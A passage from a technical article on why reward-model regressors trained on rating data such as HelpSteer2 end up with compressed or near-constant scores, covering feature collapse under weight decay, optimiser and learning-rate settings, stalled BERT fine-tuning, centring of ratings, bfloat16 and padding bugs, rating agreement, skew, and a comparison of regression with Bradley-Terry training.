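In this example the total squared error is 0.046 for a joint model and 0.063 for two separate ones. Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that a joint model never has a higher total training error than separate models with the same penalties. Their joint networks also had lower training error on all four datasets at every weight decay they tried. According to this theory, a five-attribute regressor such as HelpSteer2's is somewhat less prone to collapse in one attribute than five separate regressors.

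### Experiments on feature collapse

The theorem also predicts that, below the threshold, each optimal feature vector $h_i$ is a multiple of $w$, with a length proportional to the distance of its rating from the mean. All the features of a one-output regressor therefore lie on a single line. With no penalty, infinitely many solutions fit the ratings perfectly, and their features can span any number of directions.

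Andriopoulos and colleagues looked for this pattern in six datasets in 2024. Three contain between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of an expert controller moving a simulated robot, and the network learns to copy the controller. Two use 600,000 camera images from a driving simulator, and the network predicts speed in one and both speed and steering angle in the other. The last has 25,000 photographs of faces, and the network predicts the person's age. The researchers used four-layer fully connected networks for the robot datasets and ResNets, a standard design for images, for the rest.

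To measure feature collapse, they calculated how much of each feature vector lay outside the $n$ main directions of the features, where $n$ is the number of outputs. The features did not collapse at zero weight decay, but a small increase made them collapse. According to an appendix, however, a relatively small amount of collapse occurs even at zero, because gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms. Networks with the theory's penalties on the features and the head followed the same pattern.

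Training and test errors fell in the same runs in which the features collapsed. This is possible because features on a line can still produce every possible score. For example, a model could match the six invented ratings of the first section exactly by placing its features at 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2 along a unit vector $w$, with $b_0=2$. The theory predicts that the features of a working one-output regressor will lie on a line.

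#### When collapse reduces accuracy

When a model has several outputs, its features can lose directions that the predictions need. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues studied this in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), using five robot tasks, two artificial image tasks and one task of controlling a robot from video. The targets had between 2 and 25 components. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of both the features and the targets, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A curve on a plane has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it spans two directions. The estimate uses the ratio of each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

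Strongly collapsed networks had features with a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets, and high error on both training and test data. In one network for a running robot, the features had dimension 3.6 and the targets 5.27. With 1,000 examples or noisy targets, test error was lowest where the two dimensions were about equal, but with plenty of clean data it kept falling as the dimension of the features rose above that of the targets.

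The ratings of a single attribute have an intrinsic dimension of at most 1, so features on a line have enough dimensions to represent them. The damage in these experiments is therefore more relevant to regressors with several outputs. The experiments also show that the safe range of weight decay can be narrow. On Reacher, a simulated arm whose targets have an average variance of only about 0.01, increasing weight decay by 0.0002 could leave a network's features with too few dimensions. This fits the theory, in which the weight decay threshold is low for low-variance targets.

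Collapse has causes other than weight decay. High rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced collapse, although rates up to about 0.01 tended to prevent it. Deeper networks collapsed more than shallow ones with the same mild weight decay. On two harder tasks, with 21 and 30 outputs, the features collapsed even without weight decay. The main robot tasks and the artificial image tasks used one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

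#### Below the last layer

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, extended the search to earlier layers. They trained eight-layer fully connected networks on three robot tasks and on 240,000 timings of matrix multiplication programs, and ResNets on driving images and faces. In their definition, a collapsed layer meets four conditions:

- Its features lie almost entirely in as many directions as there are targets.
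- The structure of these features matches that of the targets.
- The layer's weights read from the same directions.
- A linear readout from the layer predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

The conditions all held in several layers near the output, not just the last one. The timing data most closely resembles a set of correlated rating attributes because each program has four measurements of essentially the same run time. In the collapsed layers, the features shrank to about one direction instead of four.

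On the driving images, Rangamani and Unal compared weight decays of 0, 0.00005, 0.0005 and 0.005. Only the largest produced collapse by their definition, but the networks with less weight decay also had low training and test losses. On synthetic data, a weight decay of 0.001 produced collapsed layers but worse predictions, a result they relate to the theorem's constant solution. A higher loss is consistent with shrinkage towards a constant, but it does not show that the outputs became constant.

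Rangamani and Unal conclude that this kind of collapse requires weight decay, which seems to conflict with the intrinsic-dimension study, which found collapse at zero weight decay. They disagree partly because they define collapse differently. The intrinsic-dimension study measured only the features, while Rangamani and Unal also require the weights to line up with the features. They note that features can occupy few directions without the weights doing so.

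### How far the theory applies to language models

The first obstacle is that a language model's features cannot be chosen freely. Two nearly identical responses get nearly identical vectors, whatever their ratings, and changing a weight to improve one score also changes others. Fine-tuning also starts from vectors that already differ between texts, whereas the theory describes only the optimum. Many language models, including the Llama family, have a normalisation layer just before the head, which gives the vectors roughly similar lengths. At the theory's optimum, a vector's length is proportional to the distance of its rating from the mean, so these models cannot reproduce that optimum directly.

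The optimiser is different too. Most of the experiments above used stochastic gradient descent, in which each step updates a weight $\theta$ by

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $g$ the gradient of the error. Training comes to rest where the pull of $\lambda\theta$ balances the gradient, which is also where the penalised loss has zero gradient. Language-model training commonly uses AdamW, whose step is

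$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\hat{m}$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat{v}$ is a running average of its square and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size but does not rescale the decay term, so the two terms no longer balance at the minimum of the penalised loss. In plain gradient descent, smaller labels produce smaller gradients while the decay term stays the same. AdamW largely cancels the change in gradient size, so the fall from 80% to 20% in the worked example need not occur.

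A comparison of weight decay settings is misleading without the learning rate and the number of steps. The default in PyTorch's version of AdamW is 0.01, as Andriopoulos and colleagues point out in the intrinsic-dimension study. The 2024 experiments used the same number for two of the three robots. Yet the total pull on the weights, which is roughly the sum of $\eta\lambda$ over all steps, can differ enormously:

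| Training run | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | Total pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer robot, 2024 experiments | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 4 million | about 400 |
| Illustrative reward regressor, default decay | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 334 | 0.00003 |
| The same, with ten times the decay | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 334 | 0.0003 |

The illustrative regressor makes two passes over HelpSteer2's 21,362 responses in batches of 128. Over the whole run, weight decay alone would shrink each weight by about 0.003% at the default setting and about 0.03% at ten times the default. In the Swimmer run, decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about $e^{400}$. The Swimmer network trained long enough to reach a balance between error and penalty, but a briefly fine-tuned reward regressor stops far short of that balance.

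None of the datasets contains ratings of responses, so the threshold remains untested on a reward regressor. A developer also cannot directly check which side of the threshold a model is on. Andriopoulos and colleagues note that $c$ belongs to the simplified model and is not directly observable in ordinary training, where a single weight decay setting covers all the parameters.

Based on the arithmetic, ordinary weight decay is unlikely to explain a constant score after short fine-tuning at a low learning rate. It is a more plausible explanation with long training, a high learning rate or an explicit penalty on the features. With plain gradient descent, a narrow label scale adds to the risk. A developer can test this by comparing the length of $w$ before and after training, then repeating the run with weight decay set to zero. If $w$ has hardly shrunk, or if the second run gives the same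 constant score, weight decay is not the cause.

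## Experiments on learning rate, warm-up, training length and seed

A regressor tends to learn the average rating before it learns to distinguish between responses. If training stops or stalls at that stage, the scores are nearly constant even though the loss has fallen sharply. Researchers have observed this early stage in small image networks and have traced stalled runs of the language model BERT to the optimiser. Studies of reward regressors mostly report the settings that worked best, so they provide little evidence about which settings fail.

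### Why the mean comes first

Learning the mean alone can remove most of the initial loss, as with HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings earlier. If the scores start at 0 and the ratings have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1, a constant score of 2.8 lowers the mean squared error by 89%, from $2.8^2+1^2=8.84$ to 1.

The first gradients favour this solution. With $c$ again standing for the head's learned constant, and bars for averages over the training data, they are

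$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=-2\,\bar{s},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-2\,\bigl(\bar{s}\,\bar{h}+\mathrm{Cov}(h,s)\bigr)$$

The gradient for $c$ depends only on the mean rating. In the gradient for $w$, the term $\bar{s}\,\bar{h}$ pushes the scores towards the mean through whatever the feature vectors have in common, and only the covariance term separates good responses from bad ones.

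It can be hard to tell from the loss curve how little a model has learned about a feature. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the ratings, a mean of zero and a variance of 0.05. Under plain gradient descent, the model learns the feature's weight 20 times more slowly than $c$. When $c$ is within 1% of its final value, the weight has reached only 22% of its final value.

| Stage of training | Mean squared error | Fall since the start | $R^2$ | Spread ratio | Calibration slope |
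|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores 0 | 8.84 | 0% | −7.84 | 0 | undefined |
| All scores 2.8 | 1.00 | 89% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Feature weight 22% learned | 0.86 | 90% | 0.14 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Fully trained | 0.64 | 93% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1 |

On a plot that starts at 8.84, the last three rows look almost the same. The column headed $R^2$ separates them by comparing the error with the variance of the ratings:

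$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

Both quantities should come from the same held-out responses. A value near 0 means the model predicts no better than a constant. As with the spread ratio, one can test for within-prompt collapse by repeating the calculation on deviations from each prompt's average.

A negative value needs a further check, because the scores may capture differences between responses and still be too high or too low overall. Such an offset does not affect the variance of the errors $r-s$. If this variance is below the variance of the ratings but the mean squared error is above the variance of the ratings, the model has learned something about the responses but its average score is wrong.

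### The early constant stage

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, studied this stage in networks trained with squared error. Their theory covers deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. They prove that, for data with a particular symmetry, such a network learns the average output faster than any other component. A bias term strengthens the effect even if it starts at zero, because a small change to it moves every output at once. A bias in the output layer acts faster than one in the first layer, whose effect passes through weights that are still small.

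They then trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on eight classes of handwritten digits. At first, the outputs moved towards the average label and hardly differed between images. The outputs separated only later. They found similar results with photographs of objects and of faces.

Removing the bias terms did not prevent the early pull towards the average, because ordinary images have a lot in common. The pull disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues copied each class of digit into its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. The last-token vectors of a language model could cause the same pull if they share a large common component, but these experiments did not include language models.

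The networks went on to learn the task, so a constant output early in training is normal. It becomes a failure if training ends or stalls at that point.

### Failed runs of BERT

The best-documented cases of stalled training in language models date from 2020. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) fine-tuned the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three early pretrained language models. Their main tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). All four are classification tasks, as is SciTail, a fifth dataset used as a check.

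They trained 25 models per setting, changing only the random seed. They counted a run as failed if it ended no better than always giving the most common answer. The default recipe raised the learning rate from zero to 2e-5 over the first 10% of steps, then lowered it back to zero. It used AdamW without bias correction and trained for three epochs (passes over the data). Their own recipe added bias correction and trained for 20 epochs.

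| Task | Most common answer | Default recipe, mean (SD) | Revised recipe, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 53 | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC, F1 score | 75 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, correlation | 0 | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, the average default run did worse than always giving the same answer, although the best of the 25 reached 67.5%.

Failed runs had an almost constant training loss, close to $\ln 2\approx0.69$, which is the loss from giving both answers a probability of one half. The loss of a stalled reward regressor would instead fall steeply as the scores approached the mean rating, then level off near the variance of the ratings.

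Mosbach and colleagues compared the gradients of a failed and a successful run on RTE. In the failed run, the lower layers had vanishing gradients while the top layers still had large ones. In the successful run, the gradients were also small for about the first 70 steps, but then grew until they were almost 100 times as large as in the failed run. The top layers of the failed models changed a great deal, but the models didn't learn the task. In several of these models, restoring the original weights of about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover BERT's ability to predict missing words.

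#### Training length

Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets cause the failures, as had seemed likely, by cutting three of the datasets to 1,000 examples. When they trained for three epochs, or about 190 steps, many more runs failed, though they don't give exact counts. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset had required, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and one of the 25 failed on CoLA. On SciTail, training on 1,000 examples for 71 epochs instead of 3 raised the average accuracy from 69.8% to 87.5% and reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 17.9 to 0.9.

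The number of steps therefore mattered more for stability than the number of examples, which mainly affected how accurate the successful models were.

Mosbach and colleagues recommend training until the training loss is almost zero. This is risky for reward regressors, because a model that fits noisy ratings exactly has also fitted the noise, and its scores on new responses may be too spread out. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for only one epoch because a second epoch sharply increased the validation loss.

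#### Learning rate, bias correction and warm-up

Adam's running averages of each gradient and its square both start at zero. The average of the squares takes longer to build up, so without a correction Adam divides by too small a number and takes steps that are too large. The correction multiplies the learning rate at step $t$ by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t}}$$

With the usual values $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, this factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Without it, the tenth step is more than six times as large as it should be.

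In 450 runs on RTE, Mosbach and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether Adam used bias correction. Three-epoch runs did clearly worse without the correction. The correction let BERT train at higher learning rates, and it helped ALBERT similarly and RoBERTa less. Training for longer at a lower rate also made the runs much more stable. PyTorch's AdamW includes bias correction, so a reward regressor trained with AdamW should not have the problem caused by omitting it.

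The evidence on warm-up is less direct. The correction acts like a warm-up because it makes the early steps smaller, but every run in the study also had a warm-up over the first 10% of steps. The results therefore don't show what happens without a warm-up or how long one should be.

#### A regression task

*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) includes one regression task, STS-B, in which BERT predicts people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. With 1,000 training examples, training for longer than three epochs raised the average result from 84.7 to 88.0 and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 1.4 to 0.4. Resetting part of the pretrained network to random weights before fine-tuning raised the three-epoch average to 87.2.

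The standard measure for STS-B is the correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, so even the shorter runs had learned far more than a constant. However, correlation doesn't measure compression, so these models could have ranked the sentence pairs well while giving scores in too narrow a range.

### Settings used for reward regressors

Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer2-Preference regressors by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for two epochs with AdamW and a batch size of 128. They tried learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 3e-6, each held constant after 10 warm-up steps. They selected 1e-6 for the five-attribute regressor and 2e-6 for the helpfulness-only regressor. These rates are a tenth or less of BERT's 2e-5, but they are not directly comparable because the Llama model is about 200 times larger.

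Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) searched much more widely in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained HelpSteer2 regressors from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. For each model, they tried ten constant learning rates from 1e-7 to 9e-6, training for two epochs with batches of 64 and 20 warm-up steps. They aimed to compare the base models at their best settings, not to describe the runs at the other rates.

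Both searches could miss compressed scores. Wang and colleagues shortlisted checkpoints by validation loss and chose the one that ranked responses best on RewardBench. To get a single score for ranking from the five-attribute regressors, the researchers in both studies looked for the best weighted sum of the attributes. An attribute whose score had become constant would have added the same amount to every response's total, leaving the order unchanged.

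These studies also don't establish how often a run fails. If 4% of seeds led to failure, five runs would still all succeed 82% of the time. Even 25 successes out of 25 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%. There seems to be no controlled study that varies the learning rate, warm-up or seed of a reward regressor and reports the spread or calibration of its scores.

#### Can the regressor reach the mean?

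Very low learning rates can leave $c$ far from the mean rating. With Adam, a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a rate of 1e-6, $c$ can move by only about 0.0003 in the 334 steps of two epochs on HelpSteer2, far too little to reach a mean rating of 2.8.

The rest of the network has to produce the mean. Llama 3.1 70B's last-token vector has 8,192 entries. Suppose the part common to all responses had a size of 1 in every entry. Moving each head weight by 0.0003 in the right direction would then raise every score by about 2.7, and changes in the lower layers would also help. Training can therefore reach a mean of 2.8, but it might not reach the mean of ratings on a 100-point scale. If it didn't, the scores would be far too low, even if they ranked the responses well.

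### Centring the ratings

Subtracting the mean rating before training and adding it back to the scores afterwards removes this problem. Two text regression experiments support this step, though neither used reward models.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) fitted linear models to a language model's internal vectors on five regression tasks about short word sequences. The researchers first centred the input vectors, which removed the $\bar{s}\,\bar{h}$ term, so $c$ alone had to fit the mean. The predictions then had a constant offset, and $R^2$ on held-out data was negative. Centring the targets made $R^2$ positive on every task.

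In *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) predicted wine critics' scores, which run from 80 to 100, from the text of their reviews. In most experiments, they trained only a small network on fixed text vectors from an OpenAI model. They compared squared error with a loss that measures the variance of the errors and therefore ignores any offset. They wanted to estimate the average score of a large collection of wines, so they judged each loss by the variance of that estimate.

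| Ratings used in training | Result with squared error |
|---|---|
| Original, 80 to 100 | Training stopped before the network had learned the large offset, and predictions were poor |
| Original minus 80 | The variance loss reduced the variance of the estimate by 22% to 42% |
| Original minus the training mean | The two losses differed by only 0.5% to 2.4% |

The first row is a case of miscalibration from stopping too early. Ye and colleagues use early stopping, which ends training when the validation results stop improving, and training ended before the offset was right.

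The second row also involves miscalibration, but not compression. Ye and colleagues estimated what the predictions should be multiplied by to make their final estimate most precise. When there are many unlabelled reviews, this multiplier is close to the calibration slope. For the squared-error models it averaged 0.61 with 1,000 labelled reviews and 0.82 with 10,000, so the predictions were too spread out. With the variance loss it was 0.97 and 0.95. The extra spread may come from the squared-error network fitting part of the offset with its weights. Reviews differ in how strongly they activate those weights, which would add variation unrelated to the wine's score.

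Even with centred ratings, the predictions can have the wrong average if weight decay also applies to $c$. Ye and colleagues give an example with two centred ratings, −1 and 1, in which a penalised squared-error fit predicts −0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.2 instead of 0. Exempting $c$ from the penalty would correct the average.

Initialising $c$ to the mean rating is equivalent to centring, provided weight decay does not pull $c$ back towards zero. Standardising also divides the ratings by their standard deviation. *DUALVIEW* (2026), a method for predicting several numbers from one text, standardises each target. There seem to be no controlled tests of any of these steps on a reward regressor, but the arithmetic and both text experiments support centring.

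#### Starting from another reward model

Wang and colleagues trained one helpfulness regressor from a Bradley-Terry model and another directly from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The first scored 92.2 on RewardBench and the second scored 93.0. They attribute the lower result to the starting scores, which could range from about −35 to 5, while the ratings range from 0 to 4.

If the mean rating were 2.8 and the average starting score −15, for example, the offset alone would add about 317 to the squared error, compared with 8 for scores that start at 0. Early training would mostly go into removing this offset. The experiment doesn't show that the offset is the cause, because the two starting models also differ in all their other weights. A third run that started from the Bradley-Terry model, with its scores shifted to the mean rating, would separate the effect of the offset from that of the other weights.

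### Adapters, number formats and token position

*RELISH* (2026) proposes a new regression head for language models. It distinguishes between training only the head, training a small set of added weights, and training the whole model. The most common added weights are low-rank adapters, which leave the original matrices fixed and learn a small correction to each.

Adapters do not by themselves make the output constant. Ye and colleagues trained adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,135 wine reviews, using squared error. The model's errors on other reviews had a variance of 3.6. Their results for another predictor imply that the wine scores have a variance of about 10, so the adapted model explained nearly two thirds of it. They did only one run and did not compare adapters with full fine-tuning. Scores can also become meaningless if a developer saves the adapters but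 not the new head, because the reloaded model then has a random head.

The number format can stop learning. Language-model training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so adding an update of 1e-6 and rounding returns the original weight. At a learning rate that gives updates of this size, almost no weight larger than about 0.0005 would ever change. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates avoids this. Scores in bfloat16 are also rounded, to steps of 1/64 between 2 and 4 and steps of one half between 64 and 128. On a wine critic's scale, many different predictions would become ties.

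The score also depends on the position from which the head takes its vector. Software usually adds padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all the texts have the same length. A head that reads the last position may then read a padding token instead of the end of the response, and the score can change with the length of the other texts in the batch.

A related error produces exact within-prompt collapse. Some models mark the end of each conversation turn with a special token, and a developer may also use that token for padding. If the software locates the end of the text by finding the first padding token, it stops at the end of the user's prompt. The model reads from left to right, so the vector at that point contains no information about the response, and every response to the prompt gets the same score.

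These number-format and token-position failures follow from how the software works, so a developer can check for them without a training experiment. Comparing the weights before and after a few training steps shows whether they are changing. To test the token position, the developer can score a good response and a nonsensical one to the same prompt, first separately and then in a batch with a much longer text. The two responses should get different scores, and the padding added in the batch should barely change either score.

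## Experiments on rating quality, skew and pairwise labels

Training settings affect whether a regressor learns from its ratings, but the ratings limit how much it can learn. HelpSteer2 is the best-documented attempt to improve rating quality. A regressor trained on it ranked subtly different responses far better than models trained on noisier datasets, although the datasets also differed in other ways. Regression roughly matched pairwise training on HelpSteer2's text responses, but pairwise training did better in two studies of videos. All these experiments measured ranking accuracy, which does not measure whether the scores were compressed or nearly constant.

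### How HelpSteer2 raised agreement

Wang and colleagues recruited about 1,000 raters through the annotation company Scale AI. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other, to make the gap between the two scores more meaningful. If the first three helpfulness ratings of a response differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. The team and Scale AI also clarified the guidelines and removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether, they excluded about half of all annotations.

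They measured agreement with a quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-b)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(a-b')^2]}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are two people's ratings of the same response, and $b'$ is a rating of an unrelated response. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rating is the response's average $m$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, the formula reduces to

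$$\kappa=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Kappa is then the share of the variance in single ratings that a model could in principle predict. This connects it to the noise formula for the spread ratio. If the training target is the average of $J$ ratings, the best possible regressor has a spread ratio of

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{J\kappa}{1+(J-1)\kappa}}$$

The table applies this formula to HelpSteer2, with $J=3$. The means and standard deviations describe the final dataset.

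| Attribute | Mean | SD | Kappa at first | Final kappa | Best spread ratio at first | Final best spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 0.465 | 0.791 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

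By this calculation, a perfect regressor trained on the first coherence ratings would have produced scores with only 62% of the ratings' spread. A developer could easily have mistaken such narrow scores for a training failure.

The final values are probably too high, because keeping the ratings that agree raises kappa even if nobody rates more carefully. The HelpSteer2-Preference data give an idea of how large this effect can be. Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare the two responses to each prompt on a scale from −3 to 3. The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. With no new comparisons, kappa rose to 0.843 when the researchers kept the three most similar comparisons for each prompt and dropped the 10% of prompts on which even those differed too much. It rose to 0.878 when they also dropped the pairs with an average preference near zero.

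Keeping only the ratings that agree most can also change the training target. Suppose five people rate a response 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4. The three closest ratings, 3, 4 and 4, average 3.67, while all five average 2.4. A regressor that learns to predict 3.67 will look well calibrated on held-out ratings selected the same way, but its scores would tend to be too extreme compared with unselected ratings from new people.

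### Accuracy after training on noisier data

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets. Open Assistant consists of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. HelpSteer is the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The table gives the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each model ranked correctly.

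| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

On the Chat pairs, which set a good response against a bad one, the models trained on older data did as well as the HelpSteer2 model or better, so they had clearly learned to tell some responses apart. On the Chat-Hard pairs, which set a great response against a good one, they stayed below 60%, where random guessing would get 50%. This pattern is consistent with noisy ratings, which obscure small differences in quality more than large ones.

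The comparison doesn't isolate noise, however, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) generated four responses to each prompt with a single 43-billion-parameter model, and raters scored each response independently. The prompts averaged 2,492 characters, and many included a reference text to summarise or search. HelpSteer2's prompts average 713 characters, and its responses are three times as long as HelpSteer's. Its two responses to each prompt always come from different sources, which include human writers and models with 8 to 340 billion parameters.

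That last change matters for within-prompt collapse. Two responses from the same model are probably more alike than one from a small model and one from a large model. If so, HelpSteer2 gives a regressor larger differences to learn within each prompt, regardless of rating quality. The standard deviation of helpfulness is consistent with this. It is 0.98 in HelpSteer, which has one rater per response, and 1.27 in HelpSteer2, even though averaging three raters should lower it by removing noise. Either the responses became more varied, or the selection of ratings made the targets more extreme, or both.

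The team also trained for two epochs on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer but for one on Open Assistant and HH-RLHF, with the same learning rate for all. HH-RLHF's labels are comparisons instead of ratings. The HelpSteer2 score benefited from a search for the attribute weights that worked best on RewardBench itself.

A weak starting model can also lead to low Chat-Hard accuracy, even when the training data is carefully filtered, so a score near 50% isn't enough to show that noisy ratings are the cause. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2 data. The version that had only been pretrained reached 53.7% on Chat-Hard, lower than any of the 70B models trained on noisier data. A version that had also been trained on example conversations reached 70.8%.

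A direct test would be to train one model on the raw HelpSteer2 annotations and another on the filtered ones, using the same responses, and then compare the spread and calibration of their scores on a third, unfiltered set of ratings.

### Why rare ratings move towards common ones

In HelpSteer2, some parts of the rating scale contain very few responses. The mean and standard deviation alone imply that at most 5.7% of responses have a coherence rating of 1 or less, and at most 8.5% have a complexity rating of 4. The limit for a helpfulness rating of 1 or less is higher, at 32%. Wang and colleagues list imbalance as a limitation of the dataset, because a model may do worse on combinations of attributes that are rare in training.

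A regressor gives rare responses scores close to the common ones when it cannot identify them with certainty. Suppose raters correctly give 5% of responses a 0 for coherence and the other 95% a 4. The model can detect one warning sign, which appears in 80% of the incoherent responses and 10% of the coherent ones. Coherent responses are so common that they still make up 70% of the responses with the sign. The best score is therefore 2.81 for a response with the sign and 3.95 for a response without it. The incoherent responses score 3.04 on average instead of 0.

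If half of the responses were incoherent, responses with the same warning sign would score 0.44 and those without it 3.27, and the incoherent responses would average 1.01. The model detects incoherence equally well in both cases, and only the proportions in the training data differ.

A common remedy is to give rare ratings more weight in the loss. In this example, counting each incoherent response 19 times gives both groups equal influence. The table compares the best scores with and without weights, both measured on the original, skewed responses.

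| Measure | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of incoherent responses | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Average score of coherent responses | 3.84 | 2.99 |
| Mean squared error | 0.61 | 1.77 |
| Spread ratio | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.40 |

Weighting brings the scores of incoherent responses closer to their true rating, but it makes the scores miscalibrated. The error rises to more than twice the 0.76 that a constant score of 3.8 would give. Responses with the warning sign now score 0.44, although their average rating is 2.81. The ranking doesn't change, because responses with the sign score lower than those without it whether or not weighting is used.

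The choice between the weighted and unweighted models depends on where the developer will use the scores. On a test set with equal numbers of coherent and incoherent responses, the weighted model would have the lower error, 2.02 against 4.80, and would be calibrated. It is therefore the better choice for a policy expected to write incoherent text half the time, while the unweighted model is better for a policy whose responses resemble the training data. Researchers who test a remedy for skew only on balanced data can miss the harm it does to calibration on ordinary data.

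The proportions can also shift after training. Mean coherence rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to stronger language models. A regressor trained on the older responses would overestimate how often newer ones are incoherent, so it would probably score a newer response too low if it contained an ambiguous sign of incoherence.

Skew also weakens the link between attributes. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues think this is probably because nearly all HelpSteer2 responses are coherent. Correctness has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in HelpSteer2. A five-output regressor can therefore learn correctness largely from the same features as helpfulness, but those features are less useful for coherence, whose ratings already vary the least.

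### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same text responses

Pairwise training might avoid some of these problems, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require the model to place a response on a scale. The closest comparison is in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each response first and then to choose the better one, saying whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They did not offer a tie, although raters could declare both responses invalid. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with several losses:

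| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Bradley-Terry, standard | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

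The standard loss treats slight and strong preferences alike. The margin version requires a larger difference in scores for a stronger preference, and the scaled version multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. Only the scaled version came close to the best regressor. The 0.3-point gap between them is equivalent to about nine of RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, too few to show that either method is better.

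Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two methods matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotations. Ratings show how much better one response is than another, but the standard Bradley-Terry loss discards this information.

The ratings and the comparisons don't contain the same information, however. Wang and colleagues report how often the two responses to a prompt received different helpfulness ratings and how often raters preferred one of them overall. Their percentages can be combined as follows:

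| Share of all pairs | One response preferred | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Different helpfulness ratings | 66% | 7% |
| Equal helpfulness ratings | 12% | 15% |

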